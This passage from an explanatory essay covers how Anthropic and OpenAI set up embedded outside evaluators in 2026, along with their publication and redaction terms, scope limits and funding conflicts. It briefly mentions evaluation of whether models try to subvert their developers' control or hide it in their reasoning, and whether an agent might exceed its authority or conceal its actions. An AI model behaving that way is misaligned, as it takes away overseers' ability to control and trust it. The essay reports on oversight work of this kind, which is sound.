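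Anthropic and OpenAI soon disagreed with evaluators over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. The companies' concern about trade secrets is at least partly legitimate, since details of how a company trains a model may help its rivals. But those details may also reveal a risk, and may be the evidence an outside evaluator most needs.

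Anthropic has gone further towards keeping its promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public.

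The first major result of this arrangement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR on how it bears on the conclusions. This is a serious limit because METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

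OpenAI has done less. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. Each has a limited task, though ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can get access to some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | An important limit |
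|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Six people for four months, with restrictions on which employees they can talk to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
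| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He welcomes the assessments but does not think they fulfil Altman's pledge, and the published terms support that view. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

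The agreements do contain one safeguard that O'Neill's argument would support. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public as essential. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. If Apollo can't independently establish something it learned from an employee, it may publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal.

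Evaluators may also have financial reasons to please the company they assess. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in that company. Yet its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which will pay for the evaluation directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* discusses this arrangement alongside an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. Independent funding would remove one reason to please the company, though an evaluator might still want to be invited back.

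None of these assessments covers the payment of invoices. They may help the clerk judge whether the model behind her agent is likely to exceed its authority or conceal what it has done, but they won't show that the agent misreads amounts in Swiss francs. She still needs her own test on old invoices to find errors like that.
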